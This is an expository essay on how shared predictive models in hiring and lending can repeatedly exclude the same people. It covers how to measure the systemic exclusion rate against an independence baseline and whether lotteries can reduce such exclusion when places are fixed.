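# Lotteries as a remedy for people whom predictive models never select

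## How ranking by a model can shut the same people out everywhere

Employers, lenders, hospitals and public agencies often have more eligible people than places. Many now use a predictive model to help them choose, which is software that has learned from past cases to estimate how likely someone is to do a job well, repay a loan or benefit from a treatment. They usually give the places to the people with the highest estimates. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) reports that over 90% of US employers screen or rank applicants by algorithm. Models are consistent and organisations tend to share them, so if one organisation turns a person down, all the others may too. Some philosophers and computer scientists have proposed allocating some or all of the places by lottery instead.

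### From a score to a decision

The *eligible pool* is everyone who meets the stated conditions for a resource, before any ranking. It could be all applicants with the required licence, or all unemployed people entitled to a training course. The model uses the organisation's information about each person to calculate a *score*, usually a number between 0 and 1.

*Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized* (Jain, Creel and Wilson, 2024) describes *top-k selection* as the standard rule for turning scores into decisions when places are scarce. Decision-makers sort the pool by score, give the k available places to the first k people and refuse the rest. The *decision boundary* is the score of the last person to get in. The *selection rate* is k/n, where n is the number of eligible people.

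Some organisations set the cutoff score in advance. Pymetrics, a company that assessed job applicants through online games, gave each application a score between 0 and 1 and recommended those above 0.5. Bommasani and colleagues report that employers typically rejected the others, often without a human looking at them. With a preset cutoff, the number of people who pass depends on the pool. Under top-k selection, the number of places is fixed and the cutoff changes with the pool, so a score that was good enough last year can be too low this year. Under both rules, the same data always produce the same result.

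Suppose that 1,000 eligible people all apply to three decision-makers that use the same ranking, and that each has 250 places, a selection rate of 0.25. All three select the top 250 people and reject the other 750. The 750 places would be enough for three quarters of the applicants if each person took only one, but they all go to the same quarter. The person ranked 251st gets nothing, like the person ranked last, even if her score was only a thousandth of a point below the cutoff.

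The example assumes that a person selected by one decision-maker can still be selected by the others. That suits interview shortlists, where a strong applicant can appear on all three. It suits final job offers much less well, because a person who accepts a job leaves the market and the next employer moves down the list. Hedden and Raghavan (2026) base an objection on this difference in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*. They argue that when the number of jobs is fixed, the number of people left without one is fixed too, however many models the employers use.

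### Many decision-makers, one ranking

*Algorithmic monoculture* means that many decision-makers rely on the same or similar models. The term comes from farming, where a single pathogen can wipe out a region that grows only one crop. Kleinberg and Raghavan's *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021) gave an early formal treatment. It notes the common worry that a shared algorithm would leave some applicants "locked out of the market", but its theorem is about employers. Two firms can each do better by switching to a more accurate shared ranking, yet together make worse hires than if both had kept using their own less accurate judgement. A shared model can therefore shut people out without improving decisions overall.

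Monoculture arises mostly because building a model is expensive, so most organisations cannot build their own and go to the same suppliers. According to Bommasani and colleagues, the customers of one hiring vendor, HireVue, included more than 60% of Fortune 100 companies and eight of the ten largest US federal agencies by May 2023. Hedden and Raghavan retell the story of Kyle Behm, a job applicant whom one firm after another rejected. He eventually learned that they all used the same hiring algorithm, which had seemingly detected his mental health condition and marked him down for it.

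Companies that share a vendor can still rank applicants differently, though. Their outcomes are identical if they all use the same model, but only correlated if the vendor adapts the model for each company. Pymetrics trained its models on at least 50 of a client's current employees in the role, which should have made the models differ between clients. But 42 of its models screened applicants at more than one company, and an applicant rejected by one of these models at one company was automatically rejected at the others that used it.

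Courts are now considering how much the distinction matters. A plaintiff in California alleges that screening software from Workday, a large supplier of personnel systems, blocked him from more than 100 jobs before any employer considered him, according to Hale (2026), in *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening, faces California lawsuit*. No court has found this true. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) quotes filings from *Mobley v. Workday* in which the company replies that it made none of the hiring decisions. Workday adds that two different companies built the three disputed features on different data, and that each customer switches them on and configures them for itself.

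Rival vendors' models can also converge without sharing any software, if they learn from the same data. Creel and Hellman (2022), in *The Algorithmic Leviathan*, point to medicine, where deep-learning systems draw disproportionately on data from patients in California, Massachusetts and New York. They also cite image recognition, where competing teams trained their models on the same public collection of photographs and the models picked up its quirks. The models rely so heavily on background texture that they classify a squirrel on a wet stone as a sea lion. Hiring and lending data are harder to get than photographs, and the law restricts which data a company may use, so vendors in those fields are probably more likely to rely on the same sources.

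Three decision-makers using the same ranking are therefore the extreme case. Most real sectors lie between that and complete independence, and the pymetrics records show more repeated rejection than chance would produce.

### One refusal leading to the next

A single decision-maker can also turn down the same people repeatedly. If an agency filled 250 places afresh every year and nobody's score changed, the ranking would select the same 250 people each time. Scores do change, but getting a place is one of the things that raises them, since a job adds experience and a repaid loan adds to a credit history. Jain and colleagues call the result *patterned inequality*, in which getting one allocation makes a person more likely to get the next and early differences become entrenched.

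*The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* (2026) contains a compact model of the process, adapted from earlier work on lending. A person with score x who gets a loan and repays it moves to x + b⁺. One who gets a loan and defaults moves to x + b⁻, and one whom the lender refuses moves to x + r. Here b⁺ is zero or positive, while b⁻ and r are zero or negative, so a refusal leaves the score where it was or lowers it. If α is the chance of repaying, a loan leaves a person better placed for the next round, on average, than a refusal whenever

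αb⁺ + (1 − α)b⁻ > r.

Some invented numbers show the effect at the boundary. Let b⁺ be 0.05, b⁻ be −0.10 and r be −0.01, and let the score be the chance of repaying. The person ranked 250th has a score of 0.700 and the person ranked 251st has 0.699. A year later their expected scores are 0.705 and 0.689, so the gap has grown from 0.001 to 0.016. With these numbers, though, anyone whose chance of repaying is below 0.6 would on average lose more from a loan than from a refusal.

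Other models produce similar results. In *Price of Fairness in Short-Term and Long-Term Algorithmic Selections* (2026), a person's score rises when she is selected and then succeeds, so a person who is not selected has no chance to raise hers this way. *Fixed Points and Stochastic Meritocracies* (2025) follows groups across generations and finds that large gaps can open between groups that started out equal, even when the selection rules are fair and meritocratic at every step. Luck gives one group a small lead, and selection by rank magnifies it. These deliberately simple models show that the mechanism can work, but they do not measure how strong it is in any actual labour or credit market.

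Jain, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic Pluralism*, describe a health care algorithm that chose patients for a programme of extra care and used their past health costs as a stand-in for their future needs. The US health system had spent less on black patients than on equally sick white patients, so the algorithm underestimated black patients' needs and made them less likely to get the extra care. This can happen even if no other organisation uses the same model, because earlier decisions affect the records that later decisions rely on. Some records are also used in more than one area of life. Credit scores affect hiring and insurance as well as lending, so a setback in one area can lower a person's chances in several others.

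The phrase "patterned inequality" comes from Eidelson's *Patterned Inequality, Compounding Injustice, and Algorithmic Prediction* (2021), where it means inequality that follows race, gender or another socially visible line. Eidelson, a legal scholar, argues that accurate prediction is enough to reproduce such inequality. If members of a group have had worse opportunities, fewer of them will be among the best performers, and even a flawless model will pass over more of them. Real models make the inequality worse, because the members of that group who would have succeeded tend to look less like earlier successes and are harder to identify. Jain and colleagues use the term more broadly, for any individual whose early refusals lower her later chances, whether or not she shares a visible trait with others in her position. The broader sense is more useful for discussing people whom a model never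 selects.

### Creel and Hellman's argument

Creel and Hellman give the most influential answer to why refusing the same people repeatedly should trouble us more than spreading the same number of refusals over different people. They first concede that a manager who interviews only applicants wearing purple shoelaces is following a silly rule but may not be wronging the applicants she passes over.

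Creel and Hellman think that one arbitrary decision by one employer generally wrongs nobody in particular. They consider three meanings of "arbitrary". If it means unpredictable, an applicant has a right to predictability, if at all, only where the employer has promised to use certain criteria or invited people to rely on them. If it means unconstrained by rules, it doesn't describe an algorithm, which is a set of rules. If it means that the criterion fails to serve the employer's own ends, the applicant must claim that the employer owes it to her to pursue its own profit efficiently, and it is hard to see where such a duty would come from. The same problem applies to the complaint that the rule treats like cases differently, since applicants are alike or unlike only with respect to the employer's purpose. Creel and Hellman make exceptions for criteria that are wrong on other grounds, such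 as race, and for settings such as criminal trials, where people have a separate right to a reasoned decision.

They then consider what happens when many firms use the same model. Suppose the few Williams College graduates in the training data happened to be poor employees, and the model learned to mark down everyone who studied there. A graduate rejected by one firm can apply elsewhere, unless the whole sector uses the model. Exclusion from a whole sector does serious harm, so it needs a justification, and an accident in the training data is not one. The harm is worse when the model covers more of the sector and when the good being allocated matters more to a person's life.

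The argument applies to sensible criteria as well as silly ones. A sensible criterion helps the company, but Creel and Hellman hold that this may not be enough to justify it when the person rejected loses access to most of the jobs or loans in a sector. Passing the usual statistical tests of fairness between groups does not solve the problem, because a model can make errors at equal rates for men and women and still misjudge the same woman everywhere it is used.

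Creel and Hellman object when models misjudge the same people every time. For a single decision, they accept a point they take from the computer scientist Michael Kearns and his co-authors, that nobody can demand fairness for a "group" defined after the fact as the people a model got wrong. Every imperfect model misjudges someone, so one can always define such a group.

The argument depends mostly on its middle step, which they do not fully defend. They list moral theories that would object to broad exclusion, including theories about people's capacities, their autonomy and their standing as equals, and say that a proper defence would take an article or a book. They also place the wrong in a pattern that no single employer creates. If they are right, an organisation may have reason to change a procedure that wrongs nobody on its own.

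Employers cannot correct a model's errors one by one, because if they could identify the misjudged applicants, they would already have a better model. Creel and Hellman favour breaking up dominant vendors, but rivals who train on the same data may go on refusing the same people. They conclude that a remedy should target the repeated rejection of the same people, and that randomness is one way to do so. In their example, ten of 1,000 applicants are well qualified. One model accepts all ten except Juan, and an equally accurate model accepts all ten except Alice. If every employer uses the first model, Juan gets no interviews. If each employer instead picks one of the two models at random for each decision, the chance that three employers in a row reject him falls from certainty to one in eight, and the models make no more mistakes than before.

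A lottery for places applies the same idea to the people in the pool. Each decision-maker fills some or all of its 250 places by chance, so a person ranked below 250th can lose one draw and win the next. The lottery adds no places, so whenever such a person gets one, someone in the top 250 does not.

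## Measuring how many people are refused everywhere

An organisation deciding whether to replace part of its ranking with a lottery first needs to know how many people the ranking never selects. *Systemic exclusion* means that every decision-maker a person applies to refuses them, or that a single decision-maker refuses them in every round it holds. The *systemic exclusion rate* (SER), which some studies call the systemic rejection rate, is the share of people this happens to.

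### What the rate counts

Suppose n people each face m decisions. Let yᵢⱼ be 1 if decision j goes person i's way and 0 if it doesn't. Then

SER = (1/n) Σᵢ (1 − yᵢ₁)(1 − yᵢ₂) … (1 − yᵢₘ).

A person's product is 1 if all her outcomes are 0, and 0 otherwise, so the formula counts the people who got nothing and divides by n. One success in ten applications takes a person out of the count just as ten successes would.

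Take the earlier example of 1,000 people and three decision-makers with 250 places each. Identical rankings leave 750 people with nothing, so the SER is 0.75. If the three decisions are statistically unrelated, each person has a 0.75 chance of refusal each time and a 0.75³ chance of three refusals, which gives an SER of about 0.42. The expected numbers of people, rounded, are:

| Places a person gets | Identical rankings | Unrelated decisions |
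| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 750 | 422 |
| 1 | 0 | 422 |
| 2 | 0 | 141 |
| 3 | 250 | 16 |

Identical rankings give the highest SER possible here, because the number of people all three refuse cannot exceed the number any one of them refuses. The SER would be lowest, at 0.25, if the decision-makers made sure that nobody got two places, so that 750 people got one each. Unrelated decisions give a higher SER than that.

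### Comparing the rate with chance

A raw SER depends on how selective the decision-makers are as well as on how much they agree. Three employers that each independently reject 90% of applicants produce an SER of 0.73. Three employers that share one ranking and each reject half produce an SER of 0.50, which is lower even though they are the monoculture. The SER also depends on how many places people apply to, because an extra application can remove a person from the count but can't add one.

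The *independence baseline* corrects for both. It is the SER that would result if each decision-maker kept its own refusal rate but the decisions were unrelated. If sⱼ is the selection rate for decision j, then

baseline = (1 − s₁)(1 − s₂) … (1 − sₘ).

Bommasani and colleagues use three firms, X, Y and Z, to explain the comparison. The observed rate is how often all three reject the same applicant. The baseline is how often X rejects one randomly chosen applicant, Y rejects a second and Z rejects a third.

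The baseline is one value of the *Poisson-binomial distribution*. This distribution gives the chance of each possible number of successes in a series of independent trials with different success rates, such as tosses of several differently weighted coins. For three decisions, the chance of exactly one success is

s₁(1 − s₂)(1 − s₃) + (1 − s₁)s₂(1 − s₃) + (1 − s₁)(1 − s₂)s₃,

and the chance of no successes is the baseline. The rest of the distribution is worth checking as well, because agreement between decision-makers also raises the number of people who succeed everywhere. In the example that number goes from 16 to 250.

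Real applicants apply to different jobs, so no single product of refusal rates fits everyone. Bommasani and colleagues multiply the refusal rates of the jobs each person applied to, then average these products over all applicants. Someone who applied only to very selective employers therefore has a high personal baseline.

In *Picking on the Same Person*, Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022) proposed the first formal metric, which divides the observed rate by the baseline. A value of 1 means that people fail everywhere as often as chance predicts. In the running example, identical rankings give 0.75/0.42, or about 1.8.

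They used the metric to test whether models trained on the same data fail the same people. In one experiment they trained pairs of models on records of 1,000 German credit contracts, one to predict whether a loan was good and the other whether it was large. The two models in a pair learned either from the same records or from separate samples. Pairs with shared records more often failed the same people, but their average error rates were nearly identical to those of the other pairs, so an organisation that checked only accuracy would have missed the difference.

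The experiments with shared models gave mixed results. A *foundation model* is a large general model that developers adapt to many tasks. In a test on photographs of faces, classifiers built on the same foundation model failed on the same faces less often than classifiers trained from scratch. A list of who buys from which vendor is therefore a poor substitute for measuring outcomes. In *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes*, Toups, Bommasani and colleagues (2023) applied the method to deployed systems for text, images, speech and medical scans.

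The 2022 ratio can exaggerate when there are many decisions. With identical rankings and a selection rate of 0.25, it is 1.8 for three decisions and 13 for ten, although the same 750 people get nothing either way. Subtracting the baseline from the observed rate instead gives 33 percentage points for three decisions and 69 for ten. This difference is easier to convert into a number of people, which makes it easier to weigh against the drawbacks of a remedy.

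### Four million applications through one vendor

The largest measurement on real applicants is the pymetrics study by Bommasani and colleagues. Their data cover 4,197,168 applications from 3,372,132 people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers, between December 2018 and December 2022. Applicants played 12 or 16 short online games meant to measure traits such as planning ability and willingness to take risks, and 12 of the games were the same for every position. Pymetrics stored the results and reused them if the person applied to another of its clients within 330 days. On average, its models labeled 41.8% of applications "do not recommend".

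Of the people who made four applications, 10% got no recommendation, compared with 4% of those who made ten. The observed rate was above the baseline at every number of applications. A goodness-of-fit test, which adds up the gaps between observed and expected counts, gave a χ² of 18,481 (p < 0.001). With so many applicants, even a small gap would be statistically significant, so the size of the gap matters more than the test result.

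The paper shows its baselines only in a chart, without figures, but their size can be roughly calculated. Its averages suggest that the refusal rate for a typical position was between 42% and 50%. If every position had a rate in that range, the baseline would be 3 to 6% at four applications and under 0.1% at ten. The true baselines are higher if some people applied mainly to selective positions. Between four and ten applications, each extra application reduced the share of people with no recommendation by about a seventh. If the decisions had been unrelated, with those refusal rates, each extra application would have reduced it by at least half.

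*AI hiring tools show racial bias* (Stanford University, 2026) and *Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds ‘clear racial disparities’* (Lichtenberg, 2026) both report that 4% of people who made ten applications were refused every time, but that is only about 20 of 522 people. The 10% figure for people who made four applications is much more reliable, because it is based on about 3,600 of 35,712 people. The study cannot show how the 84% of applicants who applied only once would have fared elsewhere.

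Lichtenberg's statement that a person who applies to two pymetrics clients gets "the same score, twice" is true only of clients that shared a model. There were 142 pairs of employers that did, but very few people applied to both employers in a pair, so most of the excess must come from different models that gave the same person the same result. All the models used the same stored gameplay, so a person who played badly one day had those results used in every application for the next 11 months. Pymetrics also trained each model to distinguish a client's staff from random profiles in its own database, which may have made the models more alike.

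The study counts "do not recommend" as a rejection, which is a reasonable approximation for positions that drew 2,404 applications on average. Some clients saw a red, yellow or green label, or one of five tiers, and could use it as they liked. The paper cites research on smaller pools in which employers shortlisted 18 to 31% of the applicants the software had ranked in the bottom half, so some people in the count probably did reach a human reader. But a recommendation only put an applicant in the group that a recruiter might look at, so the share who got no interview could be much higher than 10%.

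The data also cover only the clients of one vendor, pymetrics. A person whom four of them rejected may have got an interview from an employer that did not use pymetrics. The records end in December 2022, before employers began widely using chatbot-style models to read applications.

The same study shows how pooling decisions across positions can hide racial disparities. US regulators may investigate a job if one group's selection rate is less than 80% of the most-selected group's and the gap is statistically significant. Across all positions, pymetrics recommended 58.3% of white applicants and 52.5% of black applicants, well within that limit. When Bommasani and colleagues tested each position separately, about 11% of the positions they could test failed the standard for black applicants. Those positions received 26% of all applications from black applicants.

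Even testing group rates job by job cannot replace measuring the SER. In US census data, *Picking on the Same Person* found that failures clustered much more on the same individuals than on the same racial groups, for which the ratio was close to 1.

### What else could explain the excess

Differences between applicants, like shared software, can lift the SER above its baseline. Suppose that every employer decides alone and shares nothing with the others, but some applicants appeal more to all of them. Half the applicants face a 30% chance of refusal from each employer and the other half a 70% chance. Each employer then refuses 50% of applicants overall, so the baseline for four applications is 6.3%. The actual SER is the average of 0.3⁴ and 0.7⁴, which is 12.4%. At ten applications, the SER is 1.4%, against a baseline of 0.1%.

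The same thing happens whenever people's chances differ. If qᵢ is person i's chance of refusal at each decision, the SER is the average of qᵢᵐ, which is always at least as large as the baseline, (average qᵢ)ᵐ. The gap grows with m as a proportion of the baseline. An SER above the baseline shows that refusals fall on the same people, but the cause could be a vendor's quirk, a shared prejudice or a real difference in ability.

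To test whether ordinary hiring shows the same excess, Bommasani and colleagues used data from an experiment by Patrick Kline, Evan Rose and Christopher Walters. Between October 2019 and April 2021, the three economists sent 83,000 invented résumés to 108 large US companies and recorded which résumés led to a callback. Some of the companies probably used screening software, but they were unlikely to have relied on a single supplier. The baseline fitted these data well, with a χ² of 20.05 and a p-value of 0.69. The table compares the two datasets, using the rough calculation above in place of the pymetrics baseline.

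| Applications | Pymetrics, observed | Pymetrics, rough baseline | Kline experiment, observed | Kline experiment, baseline |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 10% | 3–6% | 28.9% | 33.3% |
| 10 | 4% | under 0.1% | 3.2% | 6.4% |

The raw rates alone would be misleading. At four applications, the companies in the Kline experiment shut out almost three times as large a share of people as pymetrics did, but only because they called back about a quarter of applicants while pymetrics recommended more than half. At ten applications, the two observed rates are nearly the same, but the rate in the Kline experiment is in line with chance, while the pymetrics rate is dozens of times higher than chance would produce.

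Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026), the authors' own summary, takes the contrast as a sign that market concentration matters. The contrast is weaker evidence than it looks, because Kline and his colleagues made their invented applicants equally appealing in other respects to isolate the effect of names, ages and club memberships. Recruiters at all 108 companies could have wanted exactly the same experience and still had almost no basis for rejecting the same applicants. Real applicants differ in ways that any competent recruiter would notice, and those differences would raise the SER above the baseline with or without an algorithm.

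The experiment did not follow individual applicants either. Each résumé generally went to only one job, so Bommasani and colleagues treated résumés as one person's if they matched on name, race, gender, age group and several other traits. The result supports the formula for the baseline, since it shows that outcomes do match the baseline when employers have little to agree on. It cannot show how much human recruiters would agree about the people who applied through pymetrics. Sarah Bana, one of the study's authors, acknowledges this in an interview, Smith's *Q&A* (2026): "There is no causal evidence in our paper."

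People also decide how often to apply, and they usually stop once they get a job. Those who reach ten applications may therefore include an unusually large number whose early applications failed, which could raise the observed SER even if every decision were unrelated to the others.

### Scoring everyone for every job

A simulation in the same study avoids that last problem by estimating what would have happened if people had applied for jobs they never tried. The researchers asked pymetrics to run 1,000 randomly chosen applicants through 495 of its models. The company had changed its systems over the years, and the run produced usable results for 939 people.

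Every applicant in the sample got a recommendation from at least 52 of the 495 models, or about 11%, so these pymetrics models excluded no one in the sample from the whole market. But nobody applies for all 495 kinds of job, many of which are in other countries or other lines of work.

Bommasani and colleagues therefore also simulated a more plausible search. They listed the models each person had faced, then added every model that shared at least one applicant with those. For example, someone who had applied for one analyst job would also face the models for every other job that its applicants had applied for. The average list grew from 1.23 models to 145. The researchers then drew models at random from each person's list and counted how many people were rejected by all the models drawn. The SER fell below 0.1% only when each person faced 25 models, compared with ten under the independence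 baseline.

The figure of 25 is an average over people with very different prospects. If the least successful applicant drew her models from all 495, she would have about a one in three chance of failing with all ten models and about a 6% chance of failing with all 25. Applicants might also need more than 25 applications, because several positions can use the same model, and applying to it again does not improve their chances.

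The simulation removes the effect of who chose to apply where. But the study has no independent measure of how good the applicants were or how well the models predicted performance, so it is unclear whether the 939 people differed from the other applicants in ability, in how they happened to play the games that day, or in both.

### When language models read the résumés

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues had 20 language models from Meta, Mistral AI, Amazon, Anthropic and OpenAI rate 60 résumés against 30 job descriptions on a scale from 1 to 10. They then simulated markets in which every firm advertised the same job and interviewed the top quarter of applicants, the same selection rate as in the running example.

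If all the firms use the same model, about 75% of applicants get no interview. To test how much variety would help, the researchers had each firm in one set of markets pick one of the models at random. With 20 firms, about 20% of applicants still got no interview. If the firms had chosen applicants at random, the expected share would have been 0.75²⁰, or 0.3%. Using different models thus closed roughly three quarters of the gap between all firms sharing one model and all firms choosing applicants at random.

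Kim and colleagues found that the SER was somewhat higher when all the firms used models from one company, or when each firm used one of the companies' latest models, than when the firms used a random mix. Both differences were small compared with the gap between using one model and using several.

The explanation is that the models make similar errors. The researchers rated the fit by hand for 450 of the résumé-job pairs. When one model rated a résumé higher or lower than the human did, the other models tended to do the same. The correlation between two models' errors was typically about 0.65, even when the models came from different companies. Coming from the same company added only 0.02, too little to distinguish from zero. More accurate models had more strongly correlated errors. The pattern also appeared in a multiple-choice test with three wrong answers to each question. When two models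 both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from choosing among the wrong answers at random.

An employer who switches vendors to avoid repeating its competitors' mistakes may therefore gain little. This supports Creel and Hellman's suspicion that breaking up a dominant vendor would not be enough. The models also agree when they are wrong, which makes it harder to attribute all their agreement to accuracy. The résumé evidence for these shared errors treats one set of human ratings as the truth, which is a strong assumption for ratings of "fit".

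The 20% figure, however, greatly overstates the share of suitable people shut out. The résumés came in equal numbers from three fields: general IT, web development, and consulting and finance. All the firms in a market advertised the same job, so 40 of the 60 applicants came from a different field. General IT and web development overlap, but a careful recruiter would still reject many of those 40 every time. Kim and colleagues accept that some exclusion may be justified when a résumé is clearly a poor fit. The models date from 2024 or earlier. If models' errors continue to become more alike as accuracy improves, the newer models that employers use now would agree even more.

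### How to take the measurement

A vendor can measure the SER across its clients, and so can a regulator that obtains the vendor's records. A single agency can measure it across its own rounds. An individual employer usually can't see what happened to its applicants elsewhere, and US agencies mostly collect totals, which don't show what happened to one person across employers. Anyone with the right records can measure the SER as follows.

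1. **Choose the people.** Start from the eligible pool and leave out anyone who lacks a stated condition. *Picking on the Same Person* gives the example of would-be lawyers who have not passed the bar exam, whom every firm can justifiably turn down. Don't drop people later because the model gave them low scores, since they are the ones the measurement is about.

2. **Choose the decisions.** Group together decisions about goods that can stand in for one another, over a period in which going without would do real harm. Shortlists for nursing jobs in one city belong together, and a nursing job and a car loan don't. State whether success means a recommendation, an interview or the place itself, because the three can give very different rates.

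3. **Link the outcomes by person.** Give each person one identifier across all the decisions, and report the SER separately for people who faced two decisions, three decisions and so on. If the models are still available, run every person through every model, as the pymetrics researchers did, so that the result does not depend on who gave up and who kept applying.

4. **Work out the baseline.** Find the refusal rate of each decision among everyone who faced it. Multiply the rates that apply to each person and average the products.

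5. **Compare the two.** Report the SER, the baseline and the difference as a number of people. To see whether chance could explain the difference, shuffle the outcomes of each decision among the people who faced it, recalculate the SER, and repeat this a thousand times. If no shuffle leaves as many people with nothing as the real data do, chance is a poor explanation.

6. **Repeat the comparison among similar people.** Sort people into bands by some measure of their qualifications that the models did not produce, such as an exam mark. Calculate refusal rates within each band and use those for the baseline. If the excess disappears, the decision-makers were agreeing about whatever the exam measures. If it stays, they were agreeing about something else, and the case for looking into the models is stronger.

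The published studies did not include the sixth step, and its result is only as reliable as the measure of qualifications. If an exam misses the same qualifications that the models miss, the excess would disappear, but that would not show that anyone deserved to be rejected.

A single agency measuring the SER over several rounds needs to account for people who leave the pool after being selected. Suppose that 1,000 people are eligible for a training course, the agency trains 250 a year, and nobody can take the course twice. After three years, 250 people have not been trained, whether the agency chose by ranking or by lottery. The SER in that case depends only on the number of places, which is the core of Hedden and Raghavan's objection about fixed numbers of jobs. Comparing the SER with the baseline is informative only if the same person can be selected more than once.

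### What the rate leaves out

The SER counts applicants who are refused everywhere, whether or not they could have done the job, so it does not show how many of them were qualified. In Smith's interview, Bana advises employers to let a random subset of applicants through the first screen and see how they fare, which would supply this information.

It also ignores capacity, which matters when measuring final job offers rather than shortlists. Kim and colleagues also simulated markets where 30 firms each hired one person and 60 applicants each took at most one job, so no more than 30 applicants could be hired, however the firms ranked them.

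In those markets, sharing a model changed who got which job. When all the firms used one model, the people who found work got jobs they liked better, because a few favoured applicants received many offers and could choose among them. The firms did worse, since the applicants with the highest human ratings were less likely to be hired than when the firms used several models. Applying to more firms also helped less. An applicant who applied to 30 firms was about twice as likely to find work as one who applied to a single firm, compared with about seven times as likely when the firms ranked applicants at random. The SER does not reflect people's preferences, so a market with a high SER can still suit the people who get hired. The researchers' measure of applicants' satisfaction averages only over those who found a job, so it leaves out everyone who didn't.

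Finally, the rate counts every refusal equally, however close it was. An agency with an SER of 0.75 might have 300 people just below the decision boundary or only ten, and a lottery among near misses would reach far more people in the first case. An agency can identify near misses by recording how often each person it never selects scores within a small margin of the boundary. It should base that margin on how much scores typically change when it retrains the model on slightly different data.

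## Checking that a lottery can reduce exclusion when places are fixed

A lottery creates no places, so it can lower the SER only if some people currently get more than one. The arithmetic is simple:

people served = total places ÷ average number of places per person served.

In the running example of 1,000 people and 750 places, a shared ranking gives 250 people three places each. Three unrelated draws with equal odds give about 578 people an average of 1.3 places each. But if the places are jobs and each person can take only one, 750 people get jobs under any method. Two papers argue from this that shared models do not exclude more people. If they are right, a lottery cannot reduce the number excluded.

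### A fixed number of jobs

*Monoculture in Matching Markets* (Peng and Garg, 2023) models a labour market with fewer jobs than applicants. Each applicant has a true value v that employers cannot observe directly. Under monoculture, every employer sees the same estimate, v + X, where X is a random error. Under polyculture, each employer uses a different model with its own error, so one applicant gets many estimates. Employers make offers to everyone whose estimate is above a cutoff, and applicants accept the offer they like best. The cutoffs adjust until employers fill all their jobs.

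People who worry about shared models tend to overlook that employers move further down their lists when offers fail. Employers with the same ranking make offers to the same people, so applicants turn down many of the offers. In the running example, the three employers end up at the person ranked 750th. With three unrelated rankings, their offers would overlap less, and each would stop at about the 370th person on its own list, provided applicants have no common favourite among the employers. About 63% of applicants would then be below any one employer's cutoff, and 0.63³, or 25%, would be below all three. That leaves 250 people without a job, the same number as with a shared ranking.

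Hedden and Raghavan make the same point about employers that hire in turn. The runner-up at the first firm is at the top of the second firm's list, because the person who beat them has left the pool. Their smallest example has three candidates, A, B and C, and two firms with one job each. Firm 1 hires first, and every ranking is equally likely.

- Under monoculture there are six possible rankings, and C goes without a job in the two that put C last.
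- Under polyculture there are 36 possible pairs of rankings. C goes without if Firm 1 puts A first and Firm 2 prefers B to C, which covers six pairs, or if Firm 1 puts B first and Firm 2 prefers A to C, which covers another six.

C's risk is one in three in both cases. Hedden and Raghavan argue that two models would lower C's risk if each firm hired everyone above a preset score, since C would need to reach that score at only one firm. But they point out that the firms would then be offering more jobs under polyculture than under monoculture.

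A shared model changes which applicants go without jobs. Suppose a market like those Peng and Garg simulate has 25 employers and jobs for half the applicants. True values range evenly from 0 to 1, and errors range evenly from −0.5 to 0.5. By their formulas, someone better than 90% of applicants has a 90% chance of a job under monoculture, and someone better than only 10% has a 10% chance. Under polyculture, the first person is almost certain to get a job and the second has no chance. The cutoffs are higher under polyculture, but a strong applicant needs only one high estimate out of 25.

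This is a reason to want more varied models, but I don't think it applies to lotteries. An equal draw for the 750 jobs would give everyone a 75% chance, regardless of ability. Polyculture does better in the model because the employers have more information about each applicant, which a draw would not give them.

The number of people hired stays fixed only if employers keep moving down their lists. *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture* (Baek, Bastani and Chen, 2025) studies markets where screening is costly and each firm can interview a limited number of people. Firms with a shared ranking then pursue the same candidates, and some searches fail. Hedden and Raghavan call this a small caveat, but the effect would be large in the extreme case where each of the three employers made 250 offers and then gave up. A shared ranking would then fill 250 jobs, while unrelated draws would fill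 about 578. Most employers with an empty post keep looking, so the real difference is probably much smaller.

### Groups, chances and repeated years

Even if the number of people without jobs is fixed, a shared model might leave out a whole race or sex. Hedden and Raghavan consider 100 candidates and 90 firms that each hire one person. Under monoculture, a group of ten gets no jobs only if the shared model ranks its members in the bottom ten. Ninety different models are unlikely all to do that, so polyculture seems safer, but the group can get no jobs even if they don't. A person can go without a job even if all 90 models rank her second, because each firm may have a different favourite.

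Whether monoculture or polyculture is riskier for groups depends on what one assumes about the models. If every ranking is equally likely, any particular ten people have the same chance of being the ten without jobs under both systems, about one in 17 trillion. If every available model puts some group at the bottom, monoculture is certain to exclude a group, but polyculture may not. If no model does so, only polyculture could exclude one. Hedden and Raghavan find none of these assumptions obviously more realistic than the others.

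A group can also be at a disadvantage when no single ranking is biased against it. Castera, Loiseau and Pradelski (2022), in *Correlation of rankings in matching markets*, study college admissions where the total number of students without a place is again fixed. They show that a group gets fewer places if its members' scores are more strongly correlated across colleges.

Suppose that two equally popular colleges have places between them for half of all applicants. Half the applicants get the same score from both colleges and the other half get unrelated scores, but the two groups do equally well at each college taken alone. Then 62% of the first group get no place, compared with 38% of the second, because someone in the second group who fails at one college has a second chance at the other. Castera and his co-authors suggest that algorithms could cause such differences if their data are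 more informative about some populations than about others. A lottery with equal draws would give both groups the same chance, so it could close this kind of gap even where it cannot reduce the total number of people without a place.

Hedden and Raghavan next ask whether monoculture is worse for people's chances of getting a job. A fixed shared ranking makes each person's chance either 0 or 1, but they argue that several fixed models do the same once the order of hiring is settled. If Firm 1 ranks the candidates A, B, C and Firm 2 ranks them A, C, B, then B goes without a job when Firm 1 hires first, and C does when Firm 2 hires first. B and C have chances between 0 and 1 only if the order is uncertain. A shared model can also include randomness, and Hedden and Raghavan doubt that fairness requires giving less qualified candidates a chance.

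A lottery can give people intermediate chances of selection, which a set of fixed models may not. With one job per person, the shared ranking guarantees 750 people a job and leaves 250 with no chance of one, while a lottery with equal odds gives everyone a 75% chance. The SER is 0.25 in both cases. Anyone who prefers the lottery must value the chance itself or think the ranking selected the wrong people.

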